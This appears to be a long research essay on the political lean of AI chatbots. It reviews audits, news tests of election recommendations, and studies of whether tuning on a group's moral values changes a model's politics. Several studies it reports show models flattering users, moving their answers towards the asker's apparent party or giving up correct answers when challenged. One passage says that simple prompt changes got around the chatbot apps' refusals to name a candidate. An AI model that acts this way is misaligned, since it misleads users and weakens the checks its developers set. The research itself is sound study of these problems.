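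In the wedding example, the bride's parents are appealing to family loyalty and parental authority, which these models weigh less heavily than most Americans do. The models would therefore probably side with the bride more often than people would, which fits the individualist advice that Jeripity Venkata found in newer versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini. Neither study shows that Democrats would like this advice better than Republicans would.

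It is also unclear when models acquire these tendencies. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied 14 models whose internal workings anyone can inspect, including versions of Llama and Qwen from before and after tuning. They recorded each model's internal activity as it read scenarios about loyalty, for example, and subtracted its average activity on other scenarios to get a "direction" for loyalty. Adding a direction to the model's activity while it was answering shifted its moral judgments predictably.

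The models already distinguished the moral foundations before tuning, in ways that matched human judgments, and tuning then changed some of this structure. Models therefore seem to learn what loyalty is from ordinary text. Tuning could still change how much weight models give it, which would fit the differences Kirgis found between developers, but that study couldn't separate the effects of tuning from those of the training text.

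### What Americans think of the answers

Showing an assistant's answers to members of both parties is a more direct way to test whether it takes a party's side. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall did this in 2025 with 24 models from eight companies. They gave the models questions on 30 political topics, worded as an ordinary user might ask them, and had 10,007 Americans compare pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. The participants made 180,126 assessments, about 18 each.

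Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). Participants saw Google's models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that participants saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. One widely used model leaned left on 24 of the 30 topics.

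The most telling result is that many Democrats also called the answers left-wing. Republicans might do so simply because they disagree with an answer, but that can't explain the Democrats' judgments. Perceived slant can differ from actual slant, since an accurate statement may sound partisan, but users decide whether an assistant belongs to one side by the slant they perceive.

When the researchers also told the models to take a neutral stance, the models expressed more ambivalence and people saw the answers as more neutral, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025). Republicans also became modestly more interested in using the models. A company can therefore reduce the lean that users notice by adding a short instruction they never see, without retraining the model.

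Other methods give similar results. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) compared chatbots' language with that of Democrats and Republicans in Congress, examined the chatbots' policy recommendations, checked how positively they wrote about politicians, and gave them political quizzes. All four methods indicated that most chatbots leaned left. Rozado wrote the report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, but its conclusion matches what Democrats told Westwood and colleagues.

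A single left–right score can hide which issues a model leans left or right on. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models available only through their developers were markedly more progressive on cultural questions than models that anyone can download. For a moral assistant, cultural questions such as abortion probably matter more than tax rates.

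Grok's lean also depends on the issue. In 2025 The New York Times put questions from an ideology survey to successive versions of the chatbot, which Musk promotes as an alternative to "woke" AI. By July 11, updates had moved more than half of its answers to the right, particularly on government and the economy, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, where many of the questions are among those with the most moral content.

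### The Washington Post's test

In June 2026 The Washington Post put questions from Westwood and colleagues' study to six newer models (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). The models had to answer in no more than 30 words and were given no information about the user. A reporter marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. To check that the results were stable, the Post asked every question five times and had another model classify the answers. That model agreed with the reporter in 98% of cases.

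The table shows the results for four of the models. The left-leaning shares and the model versions come from The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, and the right-leaning shares come from The Western Journal's *Washington Post Investigates AI Bias, Finds Every Major Chatbot Is Liberal*. "Net lean" is the left-only share minus the right-only share, and "one-sided" is their sum.

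| Model | Left only | Right only | Net lean | One-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 3% | 77 points left | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 0% | 43 points left | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 33% | 7 points left | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 0% | 7 points left | 7% |

Grok and Gemini have the same net lean, but Gemini presented both sides on 93% of the questions, while Grok took one side on nearly three-quarters of them. On transgender rights, for instance, Grok gave only the right-leaning position. Its left-leaning and right-leaning answers mostly cancelled out in the average. Someone who asked Grok about a single issue would probably get a partisan answer, and the party it favoured would depend on the issue.

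The other two models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Arya, gave only left-leaning arguments in 70% and 50% of their answers, respectively. Arya comes from Gab, a right-wing social network that advertises the model's conservative principles, yet it gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones.

Some of the one-sided answers were on plainly moral questions. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek both argued against the death penalty, which most Americans support. GPT-5.5 also endorsed higher taxes on the wealthy and electing the president by popular vote. Gemini's approach also had a drawback: when the Post asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources, only Gemini included an argument in favour.

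OpenAI and Google told the Post that they couldn't reproduce the one-sided answers. Anthropic objected that the test didn't reflect how most people use its products, and that Claude normally has more room to give context. The objection is fair, because 30 words leave little space for two positions and the reasons behind them. But the word limit can't fully explain the one-sided answers, because Gemini presented both sides within it. Small differences in the table don't mean much. With about 30 questions, one answer is worth roughly 3 percentage points, so Claude and Grok gave almost the same number of left-only answers.

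### Naming a candidate

Grok looks more conservative in tests about elections and the news. Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok more than 3,100 questions on politics, health care, foreign affairs and other news topics. Grok's biased answers mostly favoured the right, while those from the other three favoured the left, according to News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). These results show the direction of the bias but not how often it occurred. The study found that answers about elections failed 90% of the time, but that figure includes factual errors and poor choice of sources as well as bias.

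Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol leaned in opposite directions in a study published in October 2026 by Convovo, a research and design studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reports that the team asked both models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races for Congress and state governor, and told them to give one name and not to hedge. Grok recommended the Republican in 92% of its answers, and GPT recommended the Democrat in 97%. The two models chose the same candidate in fewer than 10% of the races.

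This result differs from the Post's test, in which an earlier version of Grok leaned slightly left, but the two tests involved different tasks, and Convovo's models could search the web. Grok cited a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of its answers and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. It searched more for candidates' views on immigration, taxes, crime and energy, while GPT searched more for views on health care and abortion. GPT also looked up Democratic candidates more often, and sometimes didn't look up their Republican opponents.

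Parikh then repeated the test on 30 of the races with web search switched off. GPT still chose the Democrat in 24, chose a Republican in one, and declined to choose in five. Grok chose the Democrat in three and declined to choose in 27. The sample is small, but the difference between the models is large. GPT's preference seems to come from its training, as Parikh concluded, and Grok's from what it searches for and reads.

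Hidden text may also influence Grok. UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92%, GPT chose Democrats* reports that every request to Grok included about 1,240 tokens (words or pieces of words) that the researchers could neither see nor remove. If the same text was present when search was off, it can't have produced the Republican choices by itself, but it could have affected what Grok searched for.

The source of a lean matters for the objection. Tuning a model to a group's moral judgments changes the model itself, so any resulting political lean should show up with search switched off, as GPT's did. Grok's Republican choices are not evidence of a lean in the model itself. Search also matters less for personal dilemmas, because a model can look up a candidate's voting record but has little to look up about whether a bride owes her parents a religious ceremony.

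Ordinary users wouldn't have seen these recommendations by asking the same question. Convovo used the developer interface, while the ChatGPT and Grok apps both declined to name a candidate, a difference OpenAI stressed in its reply. But Parikh found that simple changes to the prompt could get around the refusals, and the resulting recommendations largely matched the earlier ones.

Few people so far ask chatbots for help deciding how to vote. A Pew survey found that 8% of American adults had used chatbots for election information, and 40% of those, or about 3% of adults, wanted help with their vote. Many more may ask about the issues behind an election without mentioning a candidate.

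### Other countries

Tests outside the United States also tend to put models in the centre or on the left, though the meaning of those terms varies by place. In Denmark, Stephanie Brandl and colleagues tested several popular models, including those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, on a questionnaire from the news outlet Altinget that had matched voters with candidates in the 2022 general election. The models scored in the centre or to the left of it, and they tended to favour certain parties when asked for voting advice, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026).

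The models' answers to the Danish questions may still differ from the kind that count as left-wing in America. GPT-5.5's support for single-payer health care puts it on the left in the United States, but Denmark already has tax-funded health care, which parties across its political spectrum support. The same opinions could therefore put a model on the left in one country and in the centre in another, so an assistant balanced between Democrats and Republicans might not be balanced for Danes.

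Left-leaning voters in Japan who ask ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok which party to support will probably be told the Japanese Communist Party, Hall reports in Free Systems' *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*. These voters have already said that they lean left, so the answer doesn't reveal the models' own lean. But Japan has several parties on the left, and four assistants from rival companies recommend the same one. Even Grok does, though it disagreed with GPT about almost every American race.

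## How far can measurements of political lean be trusted?

An audit is a structured test of a model's answers by people or programs outside the conversation. Audits agree well enough to show that most current models lean left when a stranger asks them American political questions in the usual way. They are much less reliable for judging how far a model leans or predicting what it will tell a particular user. Researchers have varied who appears to be asking, the type of question, the wording and the product tested, and each change has affected the results.

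### The asker's politics

People in surveys sometimes adjust their answers to suit the interviewer. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) tests whether language models do the same. The researchers put three political questionnaires to six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and collected 30,990 responses. They first asked the questions without describing the asker. They then repeated many of them with an added opening sentence in which the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican or a progressive Democrat and requested the model's view.

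The clearest results come from 500 Pew survey questions on which the parties differ most. The researchers checked whether each model's answers were closer to Democrats' or Republicans' answers, using the same distance measure as Santurkar and colleagues. The ranges in the table cover the six models.

| What the asker said | Share of questions on which the model was closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
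| Nothing | 70–77% |
| "Progressive Democrat" | 85–93% |
| "Conservative Republican" | 14–43% |

The Republican label cut the share by 28 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model, and left all six models closer to Republicans on most questions. Measured by distance, the shift towards Republicans was about eight times the shift towards Democrats.

The shift toward Republicans may be eight times larger only because the models had more room to move in that direction. A model that is already closer to Democrats on 75% of questions can raise that share by at most 25 points but can lower it by up to 75. Törnberg and Schimmel favour this explanation, known as a ceiling effect, and point out that the models with the strongest left lean also moved furthest right (a correlation of 0.80). This is weak support because there were only six models, and some correlation is automatic when each shift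 is measured from the same baseline that defines the lean.

They also suggest that models treat an unknown asker rather like a Democrat. When asked which answer the person wanted to hear on the 30 most partisan questions, the models picked the Democratic answer 75% of the time for an unknown asker, 87% for the progressive Democrat and 19% for the conservative Republican. Of the models' descriptions of the unknown asker, 94% mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic, usually because of the multiple-choice format. A standard audit may therefore partly measure sycophancy towards the auditor.

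I would put it no more strongly than "may".

Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge that the models' reports about what a person wants may not reflect what produces the models' answers. The models also rated the unknown asker's politics at 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), almost exactly in the middle. And a model could treat "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as an instruction to answer like a conservative Republican. The researchers accept that this probably accounts for some of the shift.

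They also say that the baseline lean is real. All six models leaned left on all three questionnaires when the asker gave no identity. The answers hardly changed when the asker claimed to be an ordinary American, a retiree or a student. The largest average shift was 0.035 on the distance measure, compared with 0.47 on the same questions when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican. Someone who says nothing about politics can therefore expect much the same left-leaning answers as researchers got when they gave no identity.

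Real users rarely say which party they support, but they may reveal it through what they write. *AI Pandering* (2026) had language models play users with different politics who never stated their ideology. ChatGPT and Grok still adjusted to the user's apparent views over several turns on immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American college students use the study's chatbot for their ordinary queries for two weeks. The students averaged about 90 queries each. The researchers then gave models new tasks with and without each student's history. With the history, political explanations reflected the student's views more closely only when the model could infer those views. GPT-4.1 Mini inferred them at least somewhat accurately for 71% of the students, and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45%.

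Jain and colleagues separately tested how often models found no fault with the person telling the story in personal dilemmas from the "Am I the Asshole" forum. Siding with the storyteller in this way is a different problem from favoring the storyteller's political party. Giving the model a stored profile of the student raised the rate by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% for Claude Sonnet 4, but made no significant difference for GPT-5.1.

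### Questionnaires and referendums

A model can also look left-wing on one set of political questions and centrist on another. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) compared two Swiss tests. The first was Smartvote, a questionnaire that matches voters with candidates. Barmettler gave it to 66 models and compared their answers with those of 184 members of the lower house of parliament. The models generally agreed most with the left-wing parties and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party.

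The second test used 48 national referendums held between 2021 and 2026. Nine leading models read the official summary of each proposal and had to vote Yes or No. Gemini refused nearly every time, leaving eight models. Barmettler compared their votes with each party's official recommendations. Agreement with the Social Democrats was 37 percentage points lower than on the questionnaire, while agreement with the centre-right FDP was only 6 points lower. Five of the eight models now agreed most with the Centre party. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict how it voted.

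Two models voted No on almost all of the 48 proposals, with Grok supporting 3 and Mistral 8. Grok rejected 91% of the proposals that progressives favoured and 94% of those that conservatives favoured, so its votes look more like a general tendency to reject change than a political lean. Left-wing parties recommend change more often, so a model that rejects most proposals will disagree with them more than with right-wing parties, even if it has no right-wing lean.

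Barmettler concludes that models may endorse progressive principles without supporting the policies that follow from them. That fits the results, but Smartvote also asks about specific policies, such as a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. It also allows four answers where a referendum allows two, which affects the size of the drop in agreement, though probably not which party ranks highest.

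Memorization is a more serious problem. GPT-5.4's answers matched the majority vote in Switzerland on 97.9% of the proposals, and it may have learned many of the results from its training text. If the centre parties were on the winning side more often than the left, a model that repeated memorized results would look centrist. Barmettler found no significant drop in agreement with voters on referendums held after a model's release, but for some models there were only eight such votes to check.

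On the questionnaire, the models were significantly to the left of parliament in nine of 13 policy categories. Ethics, which matters especially for moral assistants, was one of the four exceptions. The test averaged about five questions per category, so it could easily have missed a modest lean. Still, an overall political score is a poor substitute for testing moral questions directly.

Those questions should be about particular cases. Blumenau and Lauderdale found that liberals and conservatives disagree more about moral principles than about concrete acts, and the principles a model endorses may likewise not match the advice it gives. A model could agree that adults should plan their own weddings and still advise this bride to invite the extended family.

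### Wording and format

Many audits use the Political Compass Test, a set of 62 statements with four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and no neutral option. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found that 10 of 12 earlier studies using the test had pressed models to pick one of the four. Without that pressure, the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions tested almost never picked one. In a sample of 100 responses from ten models, all of which picked no option, 63 gave arguments for both sides. Forcing a choice can therefore create a political position that users would rarely see.

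The choice also depended on trivial changes in wording. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when the researchers asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when they asked for its "view". Across ten such rewordings, it contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements. When the researchers asked for a piece of writing instead, such as a blog post, its majority answer changed from agreement to disagreement on 19 statements. Its distance from the centre of the compass varied, but it stayed in the left-libertarian quarter under every multiple-choice wording.

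Some models newer than GPT-3.5 have the same problem. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked nine models whether children should have the right to make the main decisions about themselves, a question closer to family advice than most items in political audits. Seven mostly answered no and two mostly answered yes, but five of the nine changed their answer in at least one of three wordings, so a single wording would have given the wrong impression of more than half the models. GPT-5 gave the same answer each time.

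Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, measured the effect of wording and format on a much larger scale. They gave the Political Compass Test to eight models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families. For each model they sampled 300 configurations, which varied the language (14 in all), the instructions, the answer labels, the order of the options and other details. They then split the variation in a model's score $C$ into two parts, where $s$ stands for the configuration:

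$$\text{Var}(C) = \mathbb{E}_s[\text{Var}(C \mid s)] + \text{Var}_s(\mathbb{E}[C \mid s])$$

A model's political score can vary when a researcher repeats exactly the same prompt, and its average score can vary from one prompt to another. Suppose a model always agrees with a statement when asked for its thoughts and always disagrees when asked for its view. A researcher who repeated only one of these prompts a thousand times would get perfectly consistent answers and never discover that they depend on the wording. The Washington Post asked each of its questions five times, which tests the first kind of variation but not the second.

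On the compass's −10 to +10 scale, changing the language often moved a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points. The order of the options can matter even more. A model that picked the first option, "strongly disagree", for every statement would score 4.36 points towards the authoritarian end. Debevc and colleagues therefore reversed the options and their labels in some configurations, so that such biases cancelled out on average.

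After this averaging, the larger models still leaned left and libertarian. The largest Gemma model's answers pointed left on about 71% of economic statements. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, scored near the centre, but its answers pointed left about 50% of the time, as they would if it were guessing. If an audit reported only the final scores, readers could mistake these near-random answers for moderate views.

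The Qwen models' economic scores also moved 0.33 points further left on average when the models used their "thinking" mode, in which they reason before answering, although this mode used different sampling settings. Debevc and colleagues didn't test the models behind ChatGPT, Claude or Grok, so the effects may be larger or smaller in those models.

Rozado shared the complaint about forced choices but found the same left lean in text that chatbots wrote freely, and participants in Westwood and colleagues' study saw it in full answers to ordinary questions. The evidence that most models lean left therefore doesn't depend on the Political Compass Test, but claims about a model's exact position on that test deserve little trust.

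### Apps and real accounts

Most researchers test models through the developer interface (API), which lets a program send thousands of questions. Most people use an app, which adds hidden instructions, tools and sometimes a memory of earlier conversations. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent the same prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini both ways. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API, and adding publicly circulated versions of the apps' hidden instructions did not reliably close the gap. The differences can be larger in sensitive conversations. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), GPT-4o referred users to outside help 40 times as often in the chat app as through the API.

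Neither study measured political lean. *What does ChatGPT say about the election* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, measured it inside people's own ChatGPT accounts. Just before the November midterms, the researchers recruited 160 users in five states with close Senate races. They used a browser extension to ask each account the same election questions four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), without being told which answers had drawn on memory.

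Memory moved answers towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations on average, less than a tenth of a point on the judges' scale. The difference seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, since the sources and tone hardly changed. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended a candidate outright. CITP describes these results as preliminary and says the numbers may change.

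The effect is far smaller than the swings that Törnberg and Schimmel produced. Nobody in the Princeton study told ChatGPT their party, and ChatGPT could write several hundred words instead of picking a letter. Many accounts may also have held little political information. When the researchers asked ChatGPT what information it had from past conversations, its answers mentioned politics, elections or government for only 41% of participants. If memory affected only those users, their answers would have moved by about 0.24 standard deviations on average, which is still small.

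CITP's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you* (2026) describes a repeat of the study with 167 users about a week after the vote. The pull towards the user's party was slightly weaker, at 0.08 standard deviations, and could have been due to chance (p = 0.07). Outright recommendations rose to 34 of 616 answers, so an audit from October would have been out of date by mid-November. Most of these recommendations favoured Democrats, and recommendations were equally common with memory on or off. The questions now asked whom the user *should have* voted for, so either the change of tense or the end of the campaign could explain the rise.

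The follow-up also allows a rough comparison between the lean all users see and the part that depends on the user. On a set of news questions used in both rounds, ChatGPT's answers favoured the Democratic side by about 0.9 points on average, roughly ten times the effect of its memory of the user. The judges were language models that may have their own slant, and news about an administration can be unflattering without being biased. But if the comparison is even roughly right, two ChatGPT users from opposite parties see mostly the same lean.

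### Testing a moral assistant

A sound audit of moral advice would first have to ask Democrats and Republicans for their own verdicts. This takes large samples, because the party gap on everyday dilemmas may be small. A survey would need about 2,450 people from each party to have an 80% chance of detecting a 4-percentage-point gap on a single dilemma where opinion is split about evenly. Averaging over a few hundred dilemmas would reveal a general pattern with far fewer answers per dilemma.

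The auditor could then have different people tell the same story. Suppose an assistant sided with the bride in the following shares of its answers:

| Who tells the story | Says she is a Democrat | Says she is a Republican |
|---|---|---|
| The bride | 90% | 70% |
| Her mother | 60% | 40% |

The result moves by 30 points when the storyteller changes, which is ordinary sycophancy, and by 20 points when her party changes, which is political sycophancy. The average across all four cells is 65%, and whether that counts as a political lean depends on the survey. If 65% of both Democrats and Republicans side with the bride, the assistant has no lean on this question, even though it is much too sycophantic. If 65% of Democrats but only 45% of Republicans do, its average answer matches the Democrats'. An audit with a single prompt would measure only one cell and couldn't tell these cases apart.

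The auditor should let the assistant answer in its own words, since the best advice may be "it depends on what your parents can live with", which a multiple-choice test would not allow. The auditor should also vary the wording and language, run at least part of the test in the apps with volunteers' real accounts, and repeat it whenever the product changes. Röttger and colleagues recommend limiting any conclusion to the setting tested. For a moral assistant, that might mean reporting a liberal lean on family advice in English rather than calling the whole model liberal.

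Some existing tests use everyday moral questions, but they don't measure how closely a model matches each party. The Political Compass Test includes questions about whether good parents sometimes have to spank their children and whether it is natural for children to keep secrets from their parents. It scores the answers with a fixed formula instead of comparing them with what each party's members think today. Russo and colleagues' Reddit dilemmas and Kirgis's scenarios are closer to everyday advice, but neither study compared the models with each party separately.

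Wang and colleagues came closest to the design in the table. They used 100 posts from "Am I the Asshole", each paired with a version that reversed who was in the wrong, and checked whether a model sided with the poster both times. That measures sycophancy but not political lean. Asking a few thousand Democrats and Republicans for their verdicts on the same 100 pairs would let researchers measure both.

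## Does giving a model one group's moral values change its politics?

Telling a language model to hold different moral values changes its answers to political questions, and tuning a model on one party's political answers changes its replies about everyday conflicts. But the objection depends on whether tuning a model on one group's everyday moral judgments also changes its politics, and nobody appears to have published a test of that.

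### Telling a model what to value

The most direct evidence comes from *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, in which Yuan, Ma and colleagues varied the moral values of 12 models and measured their politics. Nine are downloadable models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi families, and the other three are OpenAI models, including GPT-5.2.

The researchers showed each model a completed moral questionnaire, told it that the answers described its own moral orientation, and then gave it the Political Compass Test. In the version that endorsed authority, for example, the answers agreed that all children need to learn respect for authority. The researchers also ran the test with the opposite answers, so that the model rejected the value.

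Positive scores on the compass mean right-wing on the economic scale and authoritarian on the social scale, while negative scores mean left-wing and libertarian. For each model and each scale, Yuan and colleagues calculated a shift:

$$\Delta = \text{score when endorsing the value} - \text{score when rejecting it}$$

The table gives the average shift across the 12 models and the average scores behind it. The economic figure comes first in each pair.

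| Moral value | Shift | Scores when rejecting it | Scores when endorsing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | −5.76, −3.67 | 0.96, −0.34 | −4.80, −4.00 |
| Fairness | −6.52, −3.89 | 1.26, −0.40 | −5.27, −4.29 |
| Loyalty | +1.81, +5.36 | −3.60, −4.21 | −1.79, 1.15 |
| Authority | +2.90, +6.80 | −4.06, −4.50 | −1.16, 2.31 |

Care and fairness moved the models towards the libertarian left. Loyalty and authority moved them a long way towards the authoritarian end and a little to the economic right, and purity had a similar effect (+0.61 economic, +4.83 authoritarian). Moral foundations theory predicts these directions. The models were most consistent on authority, where 11 of the 12 became more authoritarian and the other didn't move. On care, at most 9 of the 12 became more libertarian.

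The sizes of the shifts are a poor guide to what matching a real group would do, because they compare full endorsement with full rejection. A model that rejects care has questionnaire answers that rate cruelty as irrelevant to right and wrong, but liberal and conservative voters both treat care as important, though they weigh it differently.

The contrast between endorsing and rejecting a value matters most for care and fairness. Most of the models already scored on the libertarian left before receiving any moral instructions, and endorsing care or fairness left them there on average. Rejecting those values moved them close to the centre. Much of the measured shift therefore probably comes from a set of values that no developer would choose.

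The pattern is reversed for loyalty and authority. Rejecting them left the models on the libertarian left, and endorsing them caused most of the movement. This result is more relevant to a developer who wants to match conservatives, but the models that endorsed authority were still slightly left of centre on economics. Conservatives endorse care and fairness as well as authority, but Yuan and colleagues varied one value at a time, so their results don't show where a realistic conservative profile would put a model.

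Some of the moral and political questions are also nearly the same. The moral questionnaire asks about pride in one's country's history, and the compass asks whether it is foolish to be proud of one's country. The questionnaire calls chastity a valuable virtue, and the compass asks whether sex outside marriage is usually immoral. A model that has just marked agreement with a moral statement can answer the matching political one consistently without any wider change in its politics.

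Yuan and colleagues compared the models with 100 British and American participants, but only on two ethical theories. One was utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that does the most good overall. Participants who mostly gave utilitarian answers scored 0.77 points further right and 1.86 points more authoritarian than those who mostly didn't. The corresponding shifts in the models were 2.35 and 1.95 points, so the models overstated the economic difference about threefold and roughly matched the social one. The researchers made no such comparison for care, fairness, loyalty, authority or purity.

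### Why prompting is not training

A model prompted with a description of a character answers as that character only while the description is in its context. Tuning changes the model itself, so the effect remains even when nobody mentions values. A model could follow a prompt about authority perfectly but learn nothing about politics from being tuned on thousands of verdicts on family quarrels.

Another result from the same study suggests that the models were playing a role. Yuan and colleagues also asked them to predict how another person with the same moral profile would answer. The shifts were mostly similar or larger. For example, the social shift for authority rose from 6.80 to 7.53, and to 9.28 when the models played a political strategist trying to win that person's vote. The models had evidently learned from text which political opinions tend to go with which moral values, and could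 apply this to anyone. Tuning might draw on the same associations, but a prompting experiment can't show that it does.

A model playing the role of a group member can also reproduce a stereotype instead of the group's actual views. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, had 23 models rate texts for qualities such as offensiveness, with and without a demographic profile in the prompt, and compared the ratings with those of real annotators who fitted the profile. Adding the profile tended to bring the models' ratings closer to those of annotators from majority groups and further from those of annotators from minority groups.

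In one example, four women rated a Reddit comment. Two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one found it very offensive. When Llama 70B answered as a woman, it put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all". The study didn't include political groups, but the same problem could easily affect them. Partisans exaggerate how far the parties' morals differ, and models learn partly from what partisans write.

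In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) gave models political identities and measured how they judged everyday moral conflicts. They chose 131 relationship dilemmas from Reddit that had divided human judges, and wrote 500 personas that combined a political ideology with age, gender, country, social class and personality. Four models rated each dilemma from 1 (the storyteller is to blame) to 5 (the other people are to blame). Ideology and personality affected the ratings most. Authoritarian-right personas blamed the storyteller most and libertarian-left personas least.

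The personas changed the amount of blame but not who received most of it. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick blamed the storyteller more than the others on average, both without a persona and with a persona of any ideology. Qwen3 blamed the others more often. No persona's ideology moved Llama's average across the midpoint, but reversing the order of the two options did, from 2.71 to 3.05.

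These averages also can't show whether a conservative persona would side with the bride's parents. Conservative personas may just be stricter with whoever tells the story, whether that is the bride or her mother.

### Tuning on liberals' and conservatives' ratings

Ali and colleagues tuned models on different groups' ratings instead of describing the groups in a prompt. Raters scored a chatbot's answers to gender-related prompts for qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness. For each of seven models, the researchers tuned one copy on liberals' ratings and another on the same number of conservatives' ratings.

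Copies of the model tuned on liberals' ratings of emotional awareness scored 5 points higher on that quality than copies tuned on conservatives' ratings, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.010). The two groups of copies didn't differ significantly on toxicity, which this tuning hadn't targeted (p = 0.500). Feedback from one political side therefore doesn't necessarily change everything about a model.

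Giving a model one group's moral values may still change its politics, which Ali and colleagues didn't test. Their raters also had few chances to express political values, because they judged how well a chatbot had answered, not who was right in a dispute. Liberals and conservatives didn't differ significantly in their toxicity ratings, so the models had little difference to learn. Raters also disagreed a good deal within each group. Agreement about toxicity was 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

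Conservatives tended to rate the same answers as more emotionally aware than liberals did, yet the copies tuned on conservatives' ratings came out less emotionally aware. A group's scores therefore don't reliably predict what a model will learn from them. One possible explanation is that the liberals' stricter ratings separated good answers from bad ones more sharply.

### From party answers to family advice

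Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, found a larger effect when they tuned models on political opinions and tested them on everyday conflicts. They matched four small models to 13 American groups defined by party, gender, education, income or marital status. They used three methods for each model and group, which made 156 versions. One method only described the group in a prompt, and the other two tuned the model on the group's most common answers to survey questions.

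The most effective method was direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely. With the same amount of training for each party, it raised the models' match with Democrats' most common answers on unseen questions from about 40% to 53%, but their match with Republicans' only from about 35% to 42%.

Zhao and colleagues then gave these models 200 posts from "Am I the Asshole" whose authors the forum had blamed. They had filtered out posts that revealed the author's politics, and the prompts didn't mention any group. Another language model rated from 1 to 5 how strongly each reply affirmed the author.

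The Democratic versions averaged 2.93 and the Republican versions 2.66. The Democratic versions scored higher for all four models, with gaps ranging from 0.12 points for Llama to 0.36 for OLMo. When the team had a fixed set of replies scored five times, the gap ranged from 0.26 to 0.34. The gap was less stable under the other tuning method, which trained only on the preferred answers. With that method, one model's Republican version affirmed authors more than its Democratic version did.

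Group matching also affected how often the models abandoned correct answers when challenged. When the researchers replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" to factual answers, the Democratic versions switched from a correct answer to a wrong one on about 10% of questions and the Republican versions on about 13%. On four other measures, including the amount of hedging in the replies, chance could explain the differences between groups.

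The researchers call these changes sycophancy, but they accept that the difference in affirmation may come from a change in moral outlook. In one of their examples, a father had refused to let his 14-year-old daughter join the school astronomy club because she was already in two clubs and he thought it wouldn't help her future. The Republican version of Llama told him he was not in the wrong. The Democratic version criticised his decision but called him a concerned parent, and so received the higher score for affirmation. This suggests a change in moral outlook, because a model that was only trying harder to please him would not have criticised him more.

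The training question most similar to this post asked whether there was too much or too little emphasis on encouraging girls. Democrats usually answered "too little", and Republicans usually answered "about right". Zhao and colleagues caution that the resemblance doesn't prove this question caused the difference. They picked the post from the ten with the largest gaps. They trained each version only once, so some of the differences between versions may be due to chance in training.

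The father's dispute with his daughter is much like the bride's with her parents. If the result holds up, tuning an assistant on a party's political opinions could change its advice to the bride. The objection depends on the reverse effect, in which tuning on family advice changes the assistant's politics. That is harder to achieve, because someone's party can be identified almost for certain from their answers to hundreds of political questions, but their opinion about one wedding is very weak evidence of it.

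### Training on other subjects

A model can still pick up politics from material that isn't political. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) tuned copies of GPT-4.1 on answers to 100 questions about music, such as requests for a song for a long drive. One set of answers came from a conservative, working-class country fan, and the other from a progressive fan of pop, indie and hip-hop. The copies' politics shifted toward those of the fan whose answers they were tuned on.

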